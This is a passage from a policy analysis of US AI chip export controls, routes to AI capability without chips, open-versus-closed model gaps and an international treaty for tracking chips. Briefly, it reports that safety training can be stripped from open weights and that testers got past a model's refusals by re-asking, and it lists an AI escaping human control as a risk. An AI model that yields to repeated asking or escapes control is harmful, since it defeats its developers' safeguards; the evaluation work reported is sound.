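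The other applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

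12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore passes the limit when it lets these companies use 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit is less than half the allowance for small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule.

A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, repeating the training of xAI's Grok 4 would take about 52 years. A customer just below the limit can therefore do useful research but can't train a leading model. The limit also affects inference. If each copy of a large model needs a few dozen chips, 758 chips might run about twenty copies, which is enough for a small business but not for a popular chatbot.

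BIS anticipated that customers might split their computing between sites, so it adds up the chips in "linked data centers" that share work, even if the only link is digital. A training run spread over several distant data centres would still count as one, if the seller or BIS found out about it. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), applies when a data centre trains models for covered companies.

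Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. A supplier has to obtain the data centre's own checks on who its tenants are and who owns those tenants. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Suppliers now have a reason to ask about tenants, which they didn't have when not knowing was a better defence.

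The control can also cover chips already installed abroad. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

BIS also narrowed the ways a foundry can treat an advanced chip as exempt, which made it harder for Chinese designers to have such chips made abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects most phone chips to gain approval eventually.

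### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The law gives BIS authority over exports, and renting out a computer is not obviously an export. BIS used to say it wasn't. It also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

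BIS's solution is to regulate the chip instead of the service. It treats a data centre that starts serving a covered company above the limit as having made a new "transfer" of the chip within the country, even though the chip hasn't moved. It also says a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. It has asked firms that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban existed for three years without the companies concerned noticing. A company that loses a large contract because of the rule would have a plausible case in court.

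### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is data centres inside the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company that can't rent chips in Johor can still rent them in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. American officials could monitor such a tenant more easily than one abroad, which is useful if the government mainly wants to see what others are training. They could also cut the tenant off, but it has the compute until they do.

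The rule also exempts data centres that serve covered companies only for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. To qualify, the company must use the system exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. The exemption could matter because DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The chips that run recommender systems can also train a language model, and McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a very large loophole.

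Companies can still apply for a licence above the threshold. BIS will decide case by case and has not said what it will consider. It expects only about a hundred more applications a year. A strict official could use the rule as a ban, while a lenient one could approve everything with a few conditions, as the H200 licences show.

ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly, partly because a week after the rule appeared, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. That is stronger evidence of Trump's view of Nvidia than of how BIS will act, and BIS blacklisted Megaspeed the same day. The February deadline will be a better test of enforcement.

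### How much time it might buy

ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that the rule will make Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute six months later than they otherwise would. In its model, every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. About half the model's uncertainty comes from not knowing how much of the renting the rule will stop.

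The Institute for Progress's numbers give a rough check. It expected China's total to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. If China lost all the rented compute and replaced none of it, it would have 6.0 million. At the same rate of growth, it would need a further

log(8.8 / 6.0) / log(8.8 / 4.6) ≈ 0.59 years

or about seven months, to reach 8.8 million. In reality China would keep some of the rented chips, through licences or evasion, and buy more at home, so the delay should be shorter. On the other hand, the rented chips are the better ones for training. Six months is believable as the result of strict enforcement, but it looks too long for the enforcement BIS has managed so far. ChinaTalk also expects China's AI models to fall behind by less than its compute does.

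Chinese companies expect to suffer. The president of Tencent told analysts training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Hindustan Times reports that both companies, like ByteDance, probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and expects smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to fare much worse. The smaller developers need a steady supply of new models to attract investors. One Chinese consultant thinks middlemen might still be able to lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The worldwide control covers those countries too, but enforcing it depends on someone checking who is leasing the capacity.

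### The costs

Nvidia warned Washington that cutting off rented chips would make China develop its own faster. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and is already considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance plan similar shifts. But Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet this demand, and observers expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. The rule therefore probably reduces China's compute for a year or two, even if it helps Chinese chipmakers later.

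American exporters also face more paperwork and risk, because they are now responsible for tenants they don't know. The new foundry rules will also affect some chip designers with no connection to China. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized" under these rules and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

Southeast Asia has more to lose from US chip controls. The investment bank Natixis estimates that customers or owners linked to China account for 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand but only about 15% in Singapore. If every unidentified tenant were also linked to China, the regional figure would be 63%. Developers have raised $48 billion in syndicated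 loans for data centres in the region since 2023, and local banks are the largest known lenders. Natixis cites a calculation that the owner of a B200 cluster funded mostly by debt has to rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Losing one large tenant, or waiting months for a licence, could therefore leave an owner unable to cover those costs.

Some of these investors were relying on a gap they could see Washington might close. Others are local firms that want chips for their own customers and now have to wait for a licence because of what their neighbours did. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expects slower investment into 2027, mainly in Malaysia and Thailand, but thinks demand from the region's businesses and governments will sustain data-centre investment.

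The losses matter to Washington too, because it relies on these governments to catch smugglers. BIS can't enter a warehouse in Singapore, for example, but the local police can. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about where its servers were going, and Malaysia is looking into whether companies re-exported chips from its territory. Malaysia says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, but it has noted that its own law permits some re-exports. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures that could include import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Threats may secure minimal cooperation, but customs officers have less reason to search hard for smuggled chips on behalf of a government whose rules are costing their country investment.

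## Can those without the chips get the capability another way?

The fifth premise of the argument for chip controls is that people who can't get the chips can't get the capability another way. This is false for using AI, because anyone can download models roughly four to eight months behind the best, and many people can pay to use the best. The premise is much closer to the truth for a developer that wants to build the next leading model or run one for millions of people, since both still take a lot of chips.

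### Downloading the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in private, adapt it with further training and remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

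Downloading a model doesn't give someone the means to build its successor, because the file contains neither the training data nor the lessons of failed experiments. Some developers publish more. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek released detailed information about the training process and design of its R1 model. Others could then copy the method too, but they would need compute to repeat it.

Instead of building a model from scratch, a group with few chips can give an existing open-weight model further training for a narrow purpose. This skips the most expensive stage of training. The American company Cursor made its own coding model this way from a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

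The main hardware requirement for running a model is memory, since the chips have to hold all the weights:

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight / 8

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server of eight can hold such a model with a little room left for the text it is working on.

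The table shows how many chips are needed just to hold the weights. The Chinese developer Z.ai built its GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion weights and designed GLM-5.5 to have about 3 trillion, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

| Weights | Bits per weight | Memory (GB) | H200s | RTX 4090 gaming cards |
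|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 4 | 17.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 750 billion | 4 | 375 | 3 | 16 |
| 750 billion | 8 | 750 | 6 | 32 |
| 3 trillion | 4 | 1,500 | 11 | 63 |
| 3 trillion | 8 | 3,000 | 22 | 125 |

Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory but can make the model worse. Even with that saving, the largest open models are too large to run on an ordinary home computer. A small company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could run one on a server it buys or rents.

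Smaller models can run on home computers, and they trail the leading models fairly closely. According to the newest estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Scores from 2026 are consistent with this. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one number, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba serves from a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 in February 2026, according to an Epoch AI table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models exactly a year earlier, scored 142.0.

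With 4-bit weights, a model of that size would fit on one gaming card. The comparison is rough, because the margins of error overlap and Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, which may perform better than a compressed copy run at home. The leading models had also improved by then, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, scored 156.6.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied a closed model would get the current best instead of something several months old, and its developer could no longer monitor or refuse any requests. No theft of this kind had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. Copying the file would not take long. If a closed model takes up about as much space as the top open ones, sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second would take

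8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits a second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours.

Recovering from such a theft is close to impossible. Barnett argues that once people know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone, even if it is. The AI Diffusion Rule, since repealed, would have restricted exports of closed models' weights as well as chips. But export rules don't prevent theft, so protection depends on the security of the developer's own computers.

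Someone who steals a model still needs the hardware in the table, and the stolen model gets no better while its developer works on the next one. If open models take about four months to match a closed one, the stolen copy is better than a free download for only about four months. Theft may therefore help a newcomer less than it first seems.

A stolen model would help a state or large company with plenty of chips much more than a thief with few. It could run thousands of copies, train the model further, or use the model's answers to teach another model, with no limit on the number of questions. If the model could automate AI research, as Barnett fears future models will, it could also use those copies to develop a successor. Chip controls limit how much a thief can do with a stolen model, though they don't prevent the theft.

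### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include the intermediate reasoning, the developer's model can learn that too. This is usually cheaper than paying experts to write good answers or letting a weaker model find them by trial and error.

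A developer using distillation still needs a model to improve and chips to train it on. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that distillation mostly helps with post-training, which refines what a model can already do. He says the big pretraining runs behind a new flagship model depend on access to compute.

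American developers say Chinese companies have distilled their models on a very large scale without permission. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation of its Claude models, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot.

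If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would come to 200 billion tokens, a fifth of what Prime Intellect used to train the small INTELLECT-1. That is an enormous amount for refining a model but not much for pretraining a large one, which fits Chan's distinction.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and told a Chinese newspaper in July 2026 that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check how they traced the accounts. But other evidence indicates that distillation is common. According to a Ukrainian summary, GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese scientific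 papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. This shows that developers use distillation, but it doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

Recent delays are better evidence of how much distillation matters. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.ai had been relying on other companies' models, and those companies were able to make access harder. According to GSMinfo, Moonshot responded to the stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic by turning to Google's and Meta's models. All of this comes from unnamed sources, but if it is right, the defence is limited by whichever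 leading developer has the weakest safeguards.

A developer that relies on distillation can learn only from models that others have released, and it mostly learns the skills it thinks to ask about. Distillation is therefore a good way to follow the leaders closely, but it seems unlikely to put anyone in the lead.

### Paying for access

Paying an AI provider for an account is the easiest route. It gives the customer immediate access to the best model on sale, without needing any AI chips. But the provider keeps control of the model, and a customer who depends on it for something important can lose access overnight.

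Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that governments make more use of that control. They could verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limit what those users ask and how much. Such rules could work well for closed models, whose developers can enforce them, though the distillation campaigns suggest that determined customers can collect a large number of answers before developers stop them.

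They would work less well for open models, because any company with enough chips can sell access to one, and a customer turned away by one host can go to another. AISI didn't use the developers' services for its own tests of open models. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was listing it as the top open-weight model on its cyber index.

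Open models are also cheap to use. AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. At such prices, someone who wants to carry out a few attacks doesn't need to own any chips.

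### Why chips still matter after copying

If one copy of a model needs 8 chips, 8,000 chips can run 1,000 copies. Someone with 8 chips has the same model as someone with 8,000 but can do only a thousandth of the work with it. If each copy can check one program a day for security flaws, 1,000 copies can check 10,000 programs in ten days, while a single copy would need 27 years.

Chips can also make up for a weaker model to some extent, because its owner can try again. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI, the British institute and its American counterpart, had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most capable closed models in earlier tests had managed six and seven out of ten. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

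1 − (1 − p)^n

A weaker model that succeeds in 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a stronger model that succeeds in 70% needs only two. Each attempt takes compute. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that a failure doesn't hurt the attacker's later chances. A real company might notice the first failure and block the rest, but the simulated network had no active defenders.

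A chip shortage most affects those who need to run many copies of a model at once, such as an army that wants to analyse all its surveillance footage or a developer that runs thousands of AI agents on its own research. DeepSeek already has the weights of its own models but still plans a huge cluster of Huawei chips just to run them. A shortage barely affects someone who wants a single working exploit.

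Low prices are weak evidence that Chinese developers have enough chips to serve their customers, because the price of one task doesn't show how many tasks a company can handle at once. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. But even an efficient model with a low price can have a waiting list if its developer has too few chips.

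### How far behind are the followers?

Several organisations have measured the gap between the leading models and models anyone can download, or between American and Chinese models. They get different results partly because they compare different things.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models with the best of all, general ability | 3 months |
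| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Comparing open with closed models differs in principle from comparing China with the United States, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, while Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some smaller ones. In practice, the two comparisons are now nearly the same. In the table Epoch AI published in May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was both the highest-scoring open model and the highest-scoring Chinese model.

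*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that an open model's gap in months is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On one widely used index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had scored 60 by then, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach that score.

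A gap of a few months can therefore be a large difference in ability. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found in May corresponded to an average difference of 8 ECI points. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

CAISI's method shows what such a difference means for the user. It treats models like students sitting an exam, and gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

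p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so DeepSeek's model should solve a typical task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time about 7% of the time.

The results also depend on who picks the tests. On DeepSeek's selection, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's, which included tests that are not public, it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points out that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI shows a growing one. The concern is fair, since CAISI is an American agency grading Chinese models, but it committed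 to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't easily train for questions they haven't seen. The eight-month gap is therefore probably a better guide than the two-month gap to how V4 Pro compares on unfamiliar work.

AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In long attacks on simulated networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models had come closer to closed ones.

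AISI warned that this might not last, because two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July suggests the warning was justified. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Across 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

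Axios reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models at finding known security flaws, though it trailed two of them at turning flaws into attacks. Epoch AI put the same model six to seven months behind the leading models, close to the gap AISI measured in 2025.

### What did the controls achieve?

Critics of the chip controls cite DeepSeek most often. In January 2025, more than two years after the first controls, it released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, unveiled four months earlier. DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price. Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, but stresses that they didn't stop this release. It argues that better algorithms and model designs have overtaken a policy based on hardware, and that developers will get around any single point of control.

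The training compute of more recent models seems to support the critics. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly an eighty-sixth of what xAI used for Grok 4. K2.5 was released less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4. But the gap in compute is partly due to Grok 4 being unusually inefficient. OpenAI's GPT-5 was released only a month after Grok 4 and scored 150.0 with perhaps an eighth of the compute, though Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The K2.5 estimate also leaves out failed experiments and the compute used for any stronger models that K2.5 learned from.

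Rhodium Group replies that efficient methods make compute more valuable rather than replacing it, because rivals with more chips can adopt DeepSeek's methods too. R1 also had less practical effect than its fame suggests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of over $65 billion a year. If they are right, the controls did not keep Chinese developers out of the most profitable part of the market.

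The measurements don't clearly support some critics' stronger claim that the gap has narrowed despite the controls. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking up to mid-2026, but later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are less favourable to this claim. Epoch AI's figure for the overall gap went from 3 months to 4, a difference too small to mean much. CAISI thinks the gap is growing.

Defenders of the controls point to what Chinese developers have said. DeepSeek had admitted by early 2025 that limited access to chips was a significant obstacle to its progress. Tencent and Alibaba have also warned about compute recently. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, because the capacity available in China couldn't make up the difference.

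These statements are good evidence that Chinese developers want more chips than they have. A company might exaggerate its problems to excuse a delay or win government support, but telling investors that its next model will be late hurts a developer, and DeepSeek complained just when the world was admiring its efficiency. The statements are weaker evidence that the shortage explains the gap in quality, since American developers constantly complain of a shortage too.

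A company can also fall behind without any export controls. Meta can buy any chip on the market and spends heavily on them, but its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, about what Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. So at least part of any lag may come from differences in methods, staff or luck. A Chinese developer that is eight months behind might be only two months behind without the controls, which would mean they have set it back six months. It might also be just as far behind, or further, if the shortage drove it to find more efficient methods. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and estimates depend heavily on what the estimator already believes about compute.

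No one has observed what strict controls would do. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800 until October 2023, and DeepSeek built its early models during that period. Rhodium Group notes that estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock vary widely and include banned H100s. Other developers reportedly used smuggled chips, and many rented compute abroad. Because Chinese developers had quite a lot of chips, the success of their models shows that the controls as enforced didn't keep China far behind, not that chips are unimportant.

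Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that American officials expected the effect to grow once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became standard outside China. The growing gap in CAISI's figures could be a sign of this, but it could also reflect the choice of tests, and some Chinese developers may have had Blackwell chips anyway.

The November 2026 limits on rented compute may provide a clearer test of whether rented chips matter. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects 2027 to show whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the level of leading Western developers. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba have the most to lose because they rely more than others on Nvidia chips abroad. If rented chips matter, these two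 should slow down more than companies that train partly on Huawei chips.

American developers tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which makes the cause of any delay harder to identify. Reuters' source blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on those defences, and said the new rule could lengthen it. Chan's distinction offers a way to tell the two causes apart. If stronger defences are the main problem, Chinese companies should struggle first with smaller updates to existing models. If the main problem is compute, those updates should continue while large new models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K4, arrive late.

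## Tracking every AI chip worldwide

Export controls limit a rival but leave the country that imposes them free to use as many chips as it likes. A government that considers some future AI too dangerous for anyone to build would need rules that bind every country, including its own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such rules as a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, the Berkeley institute that produced the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. They fear that an AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity, because nobody yet knows how to give it reliable goals.

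The agreement would stop progress towards such a system, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's AI. To enforce it, governments would have to account for nearly every AI chip in the world.

### What the agreement would require

The main limits are numerical, and Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses:

| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | The developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
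| 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP in a training run | Ban |
| Chips equivalent to 16 H100s in one place or network | The owner must register them within 120 days and keep them in a monitored facility |

The limit on training compute is low. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. The limit is this low because nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and because models trained with a given amount of compute keep getting better.

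They chose the cluster limit to fit the ceiling. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second each with 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, they manage

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second

and would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models but would find a banned run impractically slow.

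Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor registered chips continuously, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the work that owners declare. If they couldn't verify what a site was doing, the owner would have to switch its chips off.

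Monitoring would start in the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory and continue until the chips are installed. Members of the agreement could buy chips from one another fairly freely. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, because a country that built its own factories could leave the agreement and keep producing chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy either chips or chipmaking machines.

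The agreement would also restrict research into better general training methods, distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it necessary. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, what takes 16 H100s today would take

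16 / 3² ≈ 1.8

After three years, less than one H100 would be enough. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a single H100 would be enough within 15 months. Without limits on research, the register would soon have to cover individual chips and then gaming computers.

Governments would enforce the research limits partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The paper argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

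### Why the United States and China would have to cooperate

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let everyone else continue, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose a council to run the agreement and bring in other countries. It would start with only the United States and China, each of which could veto any decision.

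Export controls make this kind of cooperation harder because they give a country reason to hide its chips and to build its own chip industry, which inspectors would later have to monitor too.

The American and Chinese governments would both have reasons to object. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. But existing models could keep running, so American companies would still have the best models and most of the chips to run them. Chinese officials might see the agreement as an attempt to make that advantage permanent, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons.

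*Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a similar plan in which the countries that make advanced chips create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Each chip would report its amount of computation to both the agency and a custodian. The agency could lower the permitted amount as methods improve.

Some of the tools overlap with export controls. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI agreement, wants stricter enforcement against smuggling and continued controls on chipmaking machines, because both keep chips in places where governments can find them. These measures may make chips easier to count, but they may also make China less willing to allow a count.

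### How governments could lose the option

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement lacks political support. In his own paper, Barnett asks whether governments could still impose something like it if they changed their minds later. He lists fifteen developments that would make this harder and rates how far each could be undone:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners find ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection; nobody is willing to punish violations |
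| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; distributed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change, for example through war |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training becomes more efficient; new methods, or longer reasoning, make compute limits ineffective; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; an AI that can copy itself and run without people gets loose |

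A government can reverse its policy on inspections, but nobody can make people forget a training method or recall every copy of a file. Chips are an intermediate case because governments could collect them but would have to find them first. The ratings are one author's judgement about what could be undone, not what is likely to be. For example, states could start admitting inspectors at any time but might refuse for decades.

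Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help build another model that could, or do either after being modified. A model that automates AI research would qualify even if it seemed harmless. Such a model would also undermine limits on research, because governments can interview researchers but cannot interview every copy of a model.

Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but Barnett points out that the danger from hidden chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total. A thousand H100s, one twenty-thousandth of the world's stock, would reach the agreement's training limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days if they ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000.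 A secret project could therefore break the limit with a cluster that agencies might not find, though it would still be far from repeating the largest training runs.

New chips should be easier to track than those already sold, since so few factories make them. For chips already sold, Barnett recommends that governments start locating them now and encourage small buyers to rent from large data centres instead of owning chips. The American limits on renting are in tension with that second recommendation. If a Chinese company loses access to chips it rents in Malaysia and replaces them with smuggled ones, the United States may have slowed the company down but has also made the chips it uses harder to track.

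Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments may learn only afterwards that too many chips have spread or that a model was too dangerous to train. He therefore argues for acting early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that any particular year is too late, and advocates could make the argument every year.

### Why training is easier to control than use

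Barnett considers training much easier to control because it happens at large sites. To control the use of a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find every small cluster that could run it.

Inspectors would also have to judge what each cluster was doing. Training a new model above a compute limit is a violation whatever the model is for. Running an existing model is usually harmless, but one customer may use it for help with homework and another for help with a weapon. Inspectors could look for forbidden requests or check that chips run only approved models, but either method would reveal more about users than counting operations does.

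Scher and colleagues note that training also sends much more data between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips that are meant only to run models. This would hinder training with 2025 methods, but better distributed training would make it less effective.

The agreement controls training but lets people run existing models freely. The stated justification was that AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement needs revisiting as models improve. Open models such as GLM-5.3 are very far from superintelligence but can already produce working cyberattacks, which shows how quickly controls that don't cover inference can become inadequate against lesser dangers.

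### Mechanisms built into chips

Inspectors in every data centre would be expensive and unwelcome, so many proposals would have the chips do part of the work. The simplest mechanism checks a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

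A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough for these checks and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key, since another device could then answer in its place.

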